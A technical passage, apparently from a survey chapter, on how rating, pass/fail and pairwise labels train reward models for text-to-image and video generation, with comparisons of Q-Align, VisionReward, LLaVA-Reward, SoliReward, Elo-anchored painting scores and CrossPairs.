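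The weighted average is correct only if the five probabilities sum to one, but a VLM spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. If other words took 10 percent of the probability in the example, the result would drop from 3.63 to 3.27 even though the relative probabilities of the five words stayed the same. Q-Align avoids this by computing the probabilities over its five words alone, as *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024) describes. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that in practice the probabilities of level words usually sum to nearly one, but those of the score tokens in its own method often sum to less.

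### What single-image labels fix

Adding any amount k(c) to all the scores for a prompt leaves the comparison loss unchanged. With ratings, the squared-error loss becomes (r + k(c) − y)², which depends on k(c). The constant b in the last layer, which comparisons never change, receives a gradient of 2(r − y) from each image and settles where the average score equals the average rating. The labels therefore fix a zero point and a unit for the scores, which are measured in steps on the rating scale for squared error and in log-odds of passing for cross-entropy. Scores for different prompts also become comparable, because every image has a target on the same scale.

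Liang and colleagues used a score learned from single rated images to select images for fine-tuning the generator Muse. They generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and kept the highest-scoring one only if its score passed a fixed threshold. For plausibility, the threshold was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a rating of 4.2 out of 5. A model trained on comparisons could have picked the best of the eight, but its labels would not have shown whether that image was good enough to keep. Six annotators then compared images from the original and fine-tuned versions of Muse on 100 new prompts and found the fine-tuned version more plausible in 52 percent of cases and less plausible in 17 percent.

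A safety filter needs a threshold even more, since all of the images for a prompt may be unsafe, or none of them. However, training with cross-entropy gives a zero point that depends on the mix of safe and unsafe training images. About 40 percent of the labelled images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. If the score is the log odds of being safe, zero marks an image that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in that mix. On a service where only one image in 100 is unsafe, about 1.5 percent of images with a score of zero would be unsafe, assuming that safe and unsafe images each look the same as in the training data. Developers therefore have to reset the threshold for each use.

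The common scale also depends on how raters use it. If they give a 5 both to a flawless image from an easy prompt and to the best image that a difficult prompt is likely to produce, scores can be compared across prompts only as measures of how good each image is for its prompt.

### What the rating scale adds

People use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give image A a 3 and image B a 2, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the labels are 3 and 4, and the network learns that B is better. A comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both images.

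Averaging over several raters reduces the effect. Liang and colleagues used three raters per image, and for about 85 percent of images the three ratings were within one point of each other. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which describes a later model trained on the same data, reports that 27 annotators shared the work, so the two images in most pairs probably had different raters.

A rating scale also has few steps. Even if raters used all five grades equally often, two random images would get the same grade one time in five. Each of the roughly 18,000 images in RichHF-18K has an average of three ratings, which can take only 13 values. The averages also cluster in the middle of the scale, which makes ties more common. Training with squared error pushes the model towards giving two images with the same rating the same score, although a person who saw them side by side might easily choose between them.

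Binary labels are even coarser, and how much information they carry depends on the threshold. Only 69 of 995 RichHF-18K test images had no marked artefact or implausible detail. A pass/fail label for "no visible flaws" would fail the other 93 percent, giving an image with a slightly odd shadow the same label as one with a missing head.

### Good and bad labels

One of the first reward models for image generation learned from binary labels. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 2,700 simple prompts that specified an object count, a colour, a background or a combination of these, such as "two green dogs on the table". They collected 27,528 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had people judge whether each image matched its prompt. The labellers marked 46.5 percent good and 48.5 percent bad, and skipped the rest. The researchers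 chose binary labels because the prompts left little room for opinion, and suggested rankings for more artistic prompts.

The reward model was a small network on top of CLIP, trained with squared error on targets of 1 and 0. It also had a second task. For each good image, a program wrote altered prompts, for instance by changing "red dog" to "green dog", and the network had to give the original prompt the highest score. With N prompts c₁ to c_N, the probability it assigned to prompt i was

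P(i) = e^(r(x, c_i)/T) / Σ_j e^(r(x, c_j)/T)

where T is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. This task teaches the network to read the prompt, much like the caption pairs that Su and colleagues later added to comparison data. It improved accuracy on both familiar and new prompts.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the model scored the image people preferred higher than another image from the same prompt. It was right about 80 percent of the time on new prompts and did better than CLIP. The labellers had seen three images from one prompt at a time, so their labels may have been partly relative, because an acceptable image can look bad next to two better ones.

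The zero point mattered when they used the scores to fine-tune the generator. They trained it to reproduce its own images, weighting each by its reward, so images with a reward near zero had almost no influence. Adding a constant to every score would have made the generator learn from bad images too. Because of the scale, the average reward is also roughly the share of images that people would call good. On the test prompts, it was 0.43 for Stable Diffusion and 0.79 for the fine-tuned version. The second number is probably too high, because the fine-tuned version was trained with the same reward model.

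### Ratings with marked flaws

Liang and colleagues wanted labels that also showed what was wrong with an image. Their annotators rated each image for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. They also clicked on implausible or mismatched regions and selected the prompt words that the image did not depict correctly. Each click marked a disc whose radius was one twentieth of the image's height, and the discs from three annotators were averaged into a heatmap of the flaws.

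One network predicts all of these labels. It processes the image and prompt together, then branches into separate outputs for the heatmaps, ratings and words. The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared error on the heatmap pixels, the squared error on the ratings and the cross-entropy on the words. In the first version, each rating and heatmap had its own output layer. The second version added the name of the requested rating or heatmap to the prompt, which let the network adapt its internal features to the task and clearly improved the heatmaps of implausible regions.

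The second version's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69 for plausibility, 0.60 for aesthetics, 0.47 for match to the prompt and 0.58 for overall quality. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data reached between 0.35 and 0.40. PickScore, trained on comparisons, reached 0.35 for match to the prompt but only 0.01 for plausibility. PickScore's scores have no fixed offset across prompts, but this would weaken both correlations. The difference between them therefore suggests that the people who made the comparisons cared more about content than about small defects.

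Unlike a single score, the predicted heatmaps can show which parts of an image to redraw. Liang and colleagues turned them into masks, had Muse produce several versions with only the masked regions redrawn, and kept the version with the highest plausibility score.

### Many yes/no questions

A developer can also split one judgement into many small ones. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade 48,000 images on 18 aspects, such as clarity, lighting and hands, and converted the grades into 61 yes/no questions. The five grades for clarity, from "very clear" to "completely blurry", become four questions: whether the image is very clear, clear, not blurry, and not completely blurry. For an image of ordinary clarity, the first two answers are no and the last two are yes.

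A VLM learns to answer the questions, and the score is a weighted sum of the yeses:

R = Σ w_i × (1 if the answer to question i is yes, otherwise 0)

VisionReward learns the weights from about 44,000 human comparisons. For two images with answer lists X_A and X_B, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as σ(w · (X_A − X_B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model again with 61 adjustable numbers. VisionReward therefore uses single-image labels to train the VLM to recognize what is in a picture, and comparisons to set how much each answer counts toward the score.

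This removes the assumption that all steps on a scale are equal. If avoiding blur has a weight of 0.9 and being clear has a weight of 0.3, going from blurry to ordinary adds three times as much to the score as going from ordinary to clear. Some weights were negative at first, even though every yes was meant to be an improvement and, taken alone, correlated with human preference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the questions, and set the negative weights to zero during fitting.

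Fitting so few weights takes little data. With 200 comparisons, VisionReward ordered 77.6 percent of the HPDv2 test pairs correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 81.3 percent from 4,000 comparisons onwards. These counts exclude the 3 million answers used to train the VLM. The final model reached 81.7 percent on HPDv2, compared with 74.0 for ImageReward, 79.8 for PickScore and 83.3 for HPSv2, a reward model trained on comparisons from that dataset. On a newer test set from the VisionReward team, VisionReward led with 59.5 percent, ahead of PickScore's 57.6. Its main advantage is that a developer can see which answers produced a score.

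Asking more questions about each image does not always produce a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated by how satisfied they were with them. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as "distorted" or "photorealistic", and combined them into a score. The direct model predicted the ratings of new images more accurately, and it needed no attribute labels. However, the attribute labels came from AI models instead of people, so poor labels may explain the result.

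Collins and colleagues then built an artificial target from three known attributes. Models that learned those three attributes beat the direct model, while models that learned only other attributes did far worse. Asking many questions therefore seems worthwhile when developers know which ones matter, but it takes longer. In a related test, annotators took 53 seconds on average to decide which of two images was better overall, and about 186 seconds in total to compare them on eight attributes.

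### LLaVA-Reward: one architecture for both kinds of label

Each reward model above is built around one kind of label. LLaVA-Reward, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), can learn from either paired comparisons or single rated images. As described in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, it starts from Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. Its input is only the image and the prompt, without instructions on how to judge. The output head converts the VLM's internal representation at the end of the text into a score.

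In such VLMs the image comes before the text, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the prompt can't affect how the network processes the image. Information about the image also fades in the later layers. To compensate, the head takes the image features from before the first language layer and uses the final text representation to select the relevant ones. Zhou and colleagues keep the original VLM almost entirely frozen and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each type of judgement, so switching from prompt matching to safety only requires switching adapters.

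For paired data, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score gap divided by a constant T. For unpaired data, it is cross-entropy, with safe images as passes and unsafe images as fails. The paired data came from ImageRewardDB, whose annotators rated each image on how well it matched the prompt and on its faults. Zhou and colleagues converted these ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated image preferred. This discards the size of the rating gap, so ratings of 6 and 5 produce the same training pair as ratings of 6 and 1.

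The training sets contained 158,000 pairs for match to the prompt, 84,000 for faults and 136,000 for overall preference. Zhou and colleagues made about 70,000 of the prompt-match pairs by taking an image that matched its prompt well and replacing either the image or the prompt with the most similar other one. They trained the safety adapter on 8,100 binary labels from UnsafeBench, where about half of the images are real. No type of judgement had both pairs and binary labels, so the experiments show that the architecture can use either kind of label, but not which is better.

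Zhou and colleagues compared two ranking losses for paired data on the prompt-matching part of MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss reached 65.2 percent accuracy, and the general preference model, which uses two numbers per image, reached 66.1 percent. Removing the extra pairs lowered the general preference model's accuracy to 64.5 percent, so those pairs mattered more than the choice of loss. Zhou and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry for most purposes because the general preference model can't score a single image in isolation.

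On the same test, ImageReward, which learned from the same collection of annotations, scored 50.9 percent when ties counted against it. Without the tied pairs, it scored 64.7 percent and LLaVA-Reward scored 66.2, so most of LLaVA-Reward's lead on prompt matching comes from having fewer ties. LLaVA-Reward's lead on faults is larger. Without ties, it scored 91.2 percent and ImageReward scored 81.8. Zhou and colleagues credit the stronger backbone.

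### Tied scores

Judges that answer in words or grades often give both images in a close pair the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues observed this on MJ-Bench, where the two images often differ only slightly. The table shows their results both with ties counted as errors and with tied pairs left out.

| Judge | Judgement | Training labels or output | Accuracy with ties as errors | Accuracy without ties |
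|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Reward | Match to prompt | Pairs | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-Reward | Faults | Pairs | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-Reward | Safety | Binary labels | 55.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | Safety | Verdict in words | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| LlavaGuard | Safety | Verdict in words | 5.6 | 90.9 |
| ImageGuard | Safety | Verdict in words | 0.0 | No untied pairs |

ImageGuard, a VLM trained to detect unsafe images, gave both images in every pair the same score. But on a separate set of generated images labeled safe or unsafe, it reached an F1 score of 84.1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. A judge can therefore work well as a filter and still be useless for choosing between two images in the same class. This would also be a problem in GRPO, where the generator learns nothing from a group of images with identical scores.

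A model that outputs a continuous score can still produce many ties. LLaVA-Reward's safety adapter does so, and the gap between 55.2 and 92.1 percent implies that it tied on about 40 percent of pairs. The adapters trained on pairs hardly ever tied. The safety adapter's binary labels probably caused the ties, because they push the scores of all unsafe images towards the same extreme and don't train the network to separate a mildly unsafe image from a very unsafe one. The difference in tasks could also explain the ties, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a safety adapter on pairs to check.

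## Turning ratings into pairs, pairs into scores, and training on both

Ratings put images on a common scale but leave many images of similar quality tied. Comparisons separate those images but don't set a scale. A developer who has only one kind of label can convert it to the other without collecting new annotations, and several recent reward models train on both kinds. However, conversion adds no information to what the annotators supplied and usually discards some of it.

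### From ratings to pairs

The standard rule is to take two images made from the same prompt and count the one with the higher rating as preferred. The four bicycle images described earlier had ratings of 5 for A, 4 for B and C, and 1 for D. They form six pairs, five of which can train a reward model. The pair of B and C drops out because their ratings are equal. Zhou and colleagues made training pairs for LLaVA-Reward this way.

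These pairs also omit the size of each difference, so A's one-point win over B counts as much as its four-point win over D. They omit the level of the ratings too, since ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would have produced the same five pairs. If all four images had received a 1, the prompt would yield no pairs to train on, whereas a regression loss would still train the model to score each image low.

In return, the conversion removes the effect of strict and lenient rating habits, provided that the same person rated both images.

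Developers can also require a minimum difference between the ratings. In the example, a minimum of two points leaves only the three pairs that include D. This removes pairs whose order may be due to random error. Suppose each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If one image deserves one point more than another, the ratings reverse their order about 16 percent of the time. If it deserves two points more, they reverse it only about 2 percent of the time. But the reward model then no longer trains on close pairs, which it has to rank when a generator makes several similar images for one prompt.

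A compromise is to keep the close pairs but give them less weight. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this when they trained a VLM to judge Chinese paintings. They started from estimated scores between 1 and 5 and used them to order pairs of paintings. The weight of a pair with scores s_i and s_j was

w = min(|s_i − s_j| / τ, 1)

A pair gets full weight if the difference is at least the constant τ, and proportionally less if it is smaller. With these weights, the rank correlation between the VLM's scores and the experts' scores, which measures how similarly they order the paintings, rose from 0.660 to 0.709. The VLM itself produced the estimated scores, so they may have contained more errors than human ratings would, and weighting might help less with human labels.

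### From passes and fails to pairs

The same rule can turn binary labels into pairs, with every pass preferred to every fail. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to build a reward model for generated video. Annotators marked individual videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformities and match to the prompt. They labeled 250,000 videos for training and 50,000 from other generators for testing, made from about 20,000 prompts in total.

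Their pairs can cross prompts. Suppose a developer has ten prompts with one video each, and five videos pass and five fail. No prompt has both a pass and a fail, so pairing within prompts gives no pairs. Pairing across prompts gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. These 25 pairs come from only ten judgements, and one wrong label would spoil five of them.

A pass–fail pair says nothing about how two passes should compare. The reward model may therefore give some passes much higher scores than others because of a superficial feature, and a generator trained on those scores will learn to produce that feature. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added pairs of two passes and treated them as ties. With d as the score gap between the two videos, the loss is

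L = −μ log σ(d) − (1 − μ) log σ(−d)

where μ is 1 when the first video passes and the second fails, and 0.5 when both pass. For a pass–fail pair this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For two passes it is lowest when the scores are equal, and its gradient is the same as that of PickScore's loss for ties. The training set contained 350,000 pass–fail pairs and 150,000 pass–pass pairs.

They left out pairs of two fails because one failed video can be far worse than another. Passes can also differ this much, so Lian and colleagues suggest using pass–pass ties only where a shared pass means the difference in quality is negligible. For a bicycle image, "no missing wheels" might meet this condition, but "looks good" would not.

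The table shows the effect of changing the pairs or the loss. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly, and the average gap is the difference between its scores for passes and fails. The last two columns describe the video generator HunyuanVideo after reinforcement learning with each reward model. Human fidelity is an automatic measure of anatomy, clothing and identity from the benchmark VBench-2.0, and motion quality is a score from VideoReward. Before reinforcement learning, the generator scored 0.843 for human fidelity and −0.098 for motion quality.

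| Training of the reward model | Accuracy (%) | Average gap | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass–fail pairs | 77.63 | Not reported | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass–fail pairs and pass–pass ties | 78.48 | 3.72 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus 150,000 fail–fail ties | 77.78 | Not reported | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Pass–fail pairs, pass–pass ties and cross-entropy | 78.32 | 2.97 | 0.883 | 0.115 |
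| Cross-entropy alone | 75.99 | 1.75 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model trained using the pair loss with ties was 2.5 percentage points more accurate at ordering pairs than the model trained using cross-entropy. Most of this advantage doesn't depend on the ties, because the model trained on pass–fail pairs alone reached 77.63 percent. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the model with pass–pass ties scores 78.48 percent in one of the paper's comparisons and 78.27 in another.

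In principle, the two losses should lead to the same scores. Suppose passes and fails are equally common, and type U videos are four times as common among passes as among fails, while type V videos are twice as common. Cross-entropy then gives U a score of log 4 and V a score of log 2. If a random pass–fail pair contains one video of each type, the odds that U is the pass are 4 to 2, so the Bradley–Terry loss also gives a score gap of log 4 − log 2. The measured difference must therefore come from the ties, the training settings or how a network learns from limited data. The settings include a "reward margin" of 3.0, which doesn't appear in the printed loss and could widen the gaps by itself.

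The reward models differed much more clearly in the generators they trained through reinforcement learning than in their accuracy. Adding cross-entropy to the pair loss barely changed accuracy but reduced the trained generator's motion quality from 0.330 to 0.115. Lian and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes the scores towards two values, one for passes and one for fails, and so hides small differences. For this to explain the result, the score gaps between similar videos would have to shrink more than the rest. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, so shrinking all gaps equally would leave its training signal unchanged.

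The pass–pass ties raised human fidelity from 0.869 to 0.900. Nearly all of this gain came from the score for keeping a person's identity the same throughout a video, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score hardly changed. Lian and colleagues also trained the generator directly on VideoReward's motion-quality score, but the generator reached only 0.161 on that score, about half of what it reached with their own reward model. These are all automatic measures, and human votes would be stronger evidence.

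An appendix compares pairing within prompts and across prompts:

| Pairs used for training | Physics and deformity, familiar generator | Physics and deformity, other generators | Match to prompt, familiar generator | Match to prompt, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 76.77 | 79.22 | 76.67 | 59.26 |
| Cross-prompt | 76.74 | 79.54 | 76.39 | 60.25 |
| Both | 76.09 | 79.16 | 75.64 | 59.41 |

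The two approaches are about equally accurate, so the practical benefit of cross-prompt pairs is that they can use prompts with a single video or only one kind of label. This dataset was not a hard test of that benefit because it averaged about 15 videos per prompt.

### When a pair can cross prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) provide the theory behind this approach in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They wrote about language models, but the argument carries over to images. They assume that each combination of prompt and answer has a fixed value, and that an annotator perceives this value plus a personal error. The annotator picks the answer that seems more valuable. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the probability of picking the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The derivation does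 not require the two answers to share a prompt.

Their theory also covers how a reward model can learn when each answer typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between language models, collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, enough to estimate a separate strength for each. A reward model can learn from fewer comparisons per answer because it computes every score from features of the prompt and answer, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, the differences between the model's scores approach the true differences.

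Cross-prompt pairs also remove most of the freedom to shift scores that same-prompt pairs leave. Adding a prompt-dependent offset k(c) to the scores changes the gap between images from prompts c₁ and c₂ by k(c₁) − k(c₂), which affects the loss. Only adding the same constant to every score in the dataset is still guaranteed to leave the loss unchanged. Scores for different prompts therefore become comparable, but the zero point of the original pass/fail labels is lost. To use the reward model as a filter, a developer has to find a threshold afterwards by checking which scores separate labelled passes from fails.

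Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts can produce better labels. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts differ more on average because some prompts tend to get better answers than others. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer with probability σ(d), where d is the true gap in quality, and the gaps between answers to the same prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. About 67.5 percent of the labels will be correct. If comparing across prompts doubles the variance, the share rises to about 72.5 percent.

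However, a correctly labelled cross-prompt pair may not be useful for training. Best-of-n selection and GRPO need the order of images within a prompt, but a model can fit some cross-prompt pairs by recognising which prompt is harder. If most gymnastics videos fail and most landscape videos pass, a model could reduce its loss by giving every gymnastics video a low score, which would not help it choose between two of them. In same-prompt pairs, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The SoliReward comparison found no loss of accuracy from cross-prompt pairs, so this shortcut was probably not a serious problem there.

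The argument also depends on all the labels sharing a common standard. SoliReward's annotators judged each video against its own prompt and a written rule, so a pass meant the same thing for every prompt. Image ratings that meet this condition can also be paired across prompts. Ordinary comparisons only rank images within a prompt. If A beats B for one prompt and C beats D for another, A may still be worse than D, because both images for the first prompt may be terrible. Labels may also be partly relative when annotators see several images for one prompt together, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, so it is doubtful whether those labels can be paired across prompts.

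### From comparisons to scores

The simplest way to turn comparisons into single-image labels is to mark each winner 1 and each loser 0 and train an ordinary classifier on them. Sun and colleagues propose this as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier's log odds then estimate how likely an image is to win against a typical opponent. They argue that this is enough for choosing the best answer, which only requires scores in the right order. But because a poor image gets a 1 if it beats a worse one, and an excellent image gets a 0 if it loses to a better one, the labels do not show which images are good enough to use.

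A developer needs at least a few ratings to recover a meaningful scale. Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons in PPAINT, a dataset of 150 existing Chinese paintings, with 50 in each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). Five experts per category rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. The same experts then compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on each quality, with ties allowed. They agreed more closely on the order of the paintings when comparing them than when rating them, so the comparisons determine the order and the ratings set the scale.

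The scale is calibrated with anchors, which are images with an agreed rating. For each category and quality, Zhao and colleagues selected up to two paintings near each of the ratings 2, 3 and 4, choosing those the experts disagreed on least. They avoided 1 and 5 because the ends of the scale could distort the calibration. This gave three to six anchors per group of 50 paintings.

The calculation uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every painting starts with a value q of 1,500. For a comparison of paintings i and j, the expected result for i is

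E = σ((q_i − q_j) / τ)

and the update is

q_i ← q_i + K(o − E)

where o is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the step. Painting j moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is 32 for most pairs and 6 for pairs that include an anchor, and it shrinks slightly after each of 150 passes through the data.

After every pass, the software moves each anchor 15 percent of the way back towards a target that represents its rating. The targets for neighbouring ratings are 400 points apart. If an anchor has a target of 1,900 and the comparisons have moved it to 1,800, this step brings it to 1,815. The other paintings have no targets, but they move with the anchors because the comparisons connect them. At the end, a formula converts the values to the 1–5 scale:

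s = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

Zhao and colleagues fitted a and b to the anchors of all 15 groups together, so that a given score means the same thing in every group.

As a check, they repeated the process with Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows ties, and added a penalty for moving anchors away from their ratings. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on the order of the paintings, with a rank correlation of 0.995. Their scores differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without them. The two methods' score distributions did not differ significantly in any of the 15 groups with anchors, but differed significantly in seven groups without them.

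The values 0.157 and 0.282 measure disagreement between two calculations, not how far either set of scores is from the truth. Some of the improvement comes from the design, since both methods pull the same anchors towards the same ratings. A stronger test would check whether the final scores predict new experts' ratings of the non-anchor paintings. The experiment does show that even when comparisons alone fix the order almost completely, the scale can still depend on the method.

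Applying this to generated images would be harder. Each painting in PPAINT appears in about 24 different pairs, and a chain of comparisons connects it to every other painting in its category. An image in ImageRewardDB appears in about five or six pairs, all with other images from the same prompt. Every prompt would need its own anchors, or a developer would have to add comparisons between prompts.

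Zhao and colleagues also used the approach to train without human labels. They had a VLM compare all the pairs among 50 reference paintings and used Elo to turn its choices into scores. They then scored every other painting through comparisons with ten of these references. The weighted pairs described earlier were based on these estimated scores. The final VLM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.709 with the experts', compared with 0.557 when the VLM learned from its own direct ratings and 0.628 when it learned from the majority vote in its own comparisons.

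### Scores first, then comparisons

A reward model can also learn from both kinds of label without converting either. UnifiedReward, as Su and colleagues describe it, is a VLM trained both to rate single images and to choose between two. When it rates single images, it orders 60.0 percent of the ImageRewardDB test pairs correctly, which is better than UnifiedReward-Think, which was trained only on comparisons, but worse than the much older ImageReward. Su and colleagues think this may be because UnifiedReward can only give whole-number ratings, which are too coarse to separate close images.

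*Think Before You Score* introduces the Thinking Reward Model, which is built on a 9-billion-parameter VLM and trained first on scores, then on comparisons. For each image, the model writes a checklist suited to the prompt, typically with 8 to 14 points, answers each point with yes or no, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The first stage used about 20,000 examples of image generation and 28,000 of image editing. A larger AI model wrote the checklists and scores for these examples, and human experts reviewed the checklists and calibrated the scores.

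This stage can leave close images tied, so the second stage uses about 4,000 easy, medium and hard pairs. The model still scores each image separately. It writes eight evaluations of the preferred image and eight of the rejected one, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the evaluations that best reflect the preference.

The researchers first based the reward on the Bradley–Terry formula. An evaluation that gave the preferred image a score of s⁺ earned the average of

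σ((s⁺ − s⁻ − m) / τ)

over the eight scores s⁻ of the rejected image, where m is a margin and τ a constant. Evaluations of the rejected image earned more for scoring it lower. The scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, which the paper calls score polarisation. The cause is the same as for the unlimited score gaps described earlier. On a scale with fixed ends, the scores move towards 0 and 10. A decent image that lost to a slightly better one may then end up with the score of a useless one.

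The remedy was to make the reward all or nothing, because subtracting the margin m inside the formula still lets the reward rise with the gap. An evaluation of the preferred image gets 1 if its score exceeds the rejected image's average score by more than m, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected image gets 1 if its score is more than m below the preferred image's average. For image generation, m was 0.05 on a normalised scale. If the rejected image averages 0.60, scores of 0.70 and 0.95 for the preferred image both get 1. Once all 16 evaluations get 1, none is better than the group's average, so the preference reward stops pushing the scores apart.

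The table gives the model's accuracy on two sets of image comparisons, GenAI-T2I and MMRB2-T2I. The first two result columns leave out pairs with equal scores, and the last two count each of them as half correct.

| Stage | GenAI-T2I, no ties | MMRB2-T2I, no ties | GenAI-T2I, with ties | MMRB2-T2I, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | 58.9 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| After training on scores | 70.1 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 62.8 |
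| After training on pairs | 71.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 63.9 |

Training on the pairs added 1.1 and 2.1 points without ties, but only 0.7 and 1.1 points with them. The pairs helped more in image editing, raising accuracy on the editing part of MMRB2 from 53.0 to 58.2 percent. Most of the total improvement in image generation came from training on the scores, although that stage also had far more examples. The paper's plot of the score distributions shows that the remedy for polarisation keeps scores from spreading to the ends of the scale. The paper gives no accuracy for the version with the Bradley–Terry reward, so it is unclear how much the remedy improves the ordering of images.

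SoliReward's less successful combination applied a pair loss and cross-entropy at the same time, to labels that all came from the same pass/fail judgements. The Thinking Reward Model's second stage added new information about close images. That new information may matter more than the order of the stages, but neither project tested which explanation is right.

### Pairs with one image and two prompts

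The pairs discussed so far contain two images. Su and colleagues instead kept the image fixed and varied the prompt, to repair the damage that preference training does to a VLM's understanding of images. On the caption tests described earlier, HPSv3 picked the correct caption 76.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 89.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM they say it is built on. On tests of where objects are, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 85.9 percent in one case and from 89.2 to 79.1 percent in another.

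The size of this drop is uncertain, because the HPSv3 paper names the older Qwen2-VL as its starting point. But Su and colleagues found a similar loss in their own smaller VLM, whose training they controlled. Changing fewer weights during training helped only slightly, and averaging the weights of the original and trained models did not help. Training the VLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an image fits its prompt kept most of its visual reasoning but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points.

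Their solution, CrossPairs, uses the Bradley–Terry loss with two prompts for one image x:

L = −log σ(r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l))

Here c_w is a correct description and c_l an incorrect one. The score can be split into two parts, r(x, c) = g(x) + a(x, c), where g(x) is the image's average score over all prompts and a(x, c) depends on how well the image fits the prompt c. In a CrossPair, g(x) cancels out, so the network can't reduce the loss by recognising a sharp or attractive image and has to compare the image with the text. In an ordinary pair, which has two images and one prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out instead.

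Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets of images with questions or captions. A wrong caption for a photograph of three dogs might give the number as two or four. Other wrong captions replace "left" with "right" or swap the colours of two objects. Most of the images are photographs or computer-rendered scenes, and only about 2,000 pairs use AI-generated images. CrossPairs made up 24 percent of the training data, and the rest was 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB.

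The added pairs restored accuracy on the caption tests almost to its original level. Accuracy on human preferences stayed at 66.3 percent on ImageRewardDB and rose from 63.2 to 63.6 percent on Pick-a-Pic. Accuracy also improved on ordinary pairs of generated images, rising from 62.4 to 68.0 percent on the part of MJ-Bench that tests how well images match the prompt. The gains there were 8.9 points for counting, 7.9 for position, and 6.9 for actions, although none of the altered captions targeted actions. On one caption test of spatial relations, however, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 74.5 percent.

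The reward models trained with and without CrossPairs had the same preference accuracy on ImageRewardDB but very different effects in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues used each to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tested the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. With CrossPairs, the generator's accuracy reached 61.5 percent after 50 iterations. Without them, it fell from about 46 percent at iteration 10 to about 39 percent at iteration 50. GenEval favours the model trained with CrossPairs because it tests the same skills that those pairs cover. Both generators scored 6.42 on an automatic measure of aesthetic quality.

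In best-of-n selection, the version without CrossPairs was only slightly worse than the full model. With 50 candidates per prompt, the full model reached 64.5 percent on GenEval with the generator SD-Turbo and 78.1 percent with FLUX.1-Schnell, compared with 62.4 and 75.5 percent for HPSv3.

The pair format seems to contribute to the gains. Su and colleagues also trained a model on the same extra data written as questions and answers, combining a language model's usual next-word loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on preferences. It reached 82.2 percent on the caption tests and 65.2 percent on ImageRewardDB, compared with 85.3 and 66.3 percent for CrossPairs. With a different VLM, SmolVLM2, preference training lowered the caption score from 76.1 to 69.4 percent, and CrossPairs brought it back only to 73.6. The researchers did not test other proportions of CrossPairs, which might recover more.

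## How consistently people compare images and how consistently they rate them

Paired data is often preferred because comparing two images seems easier than rating one on a scale, so people should agree more about the result. Two projects, neither of which used generated images, tested this by giving the same people both tasks. Experts on Chinese painting agreed more when they compared paintings, but annotators of generated videos agreed more when they judged one video at a time.

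### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs.

Raw agreement depends on the number of options. Two people who choose at random between images A and B agree half the time, but if they can also call a tie, they agree only a third of the time. Fleiss's κ corrects for this:

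κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

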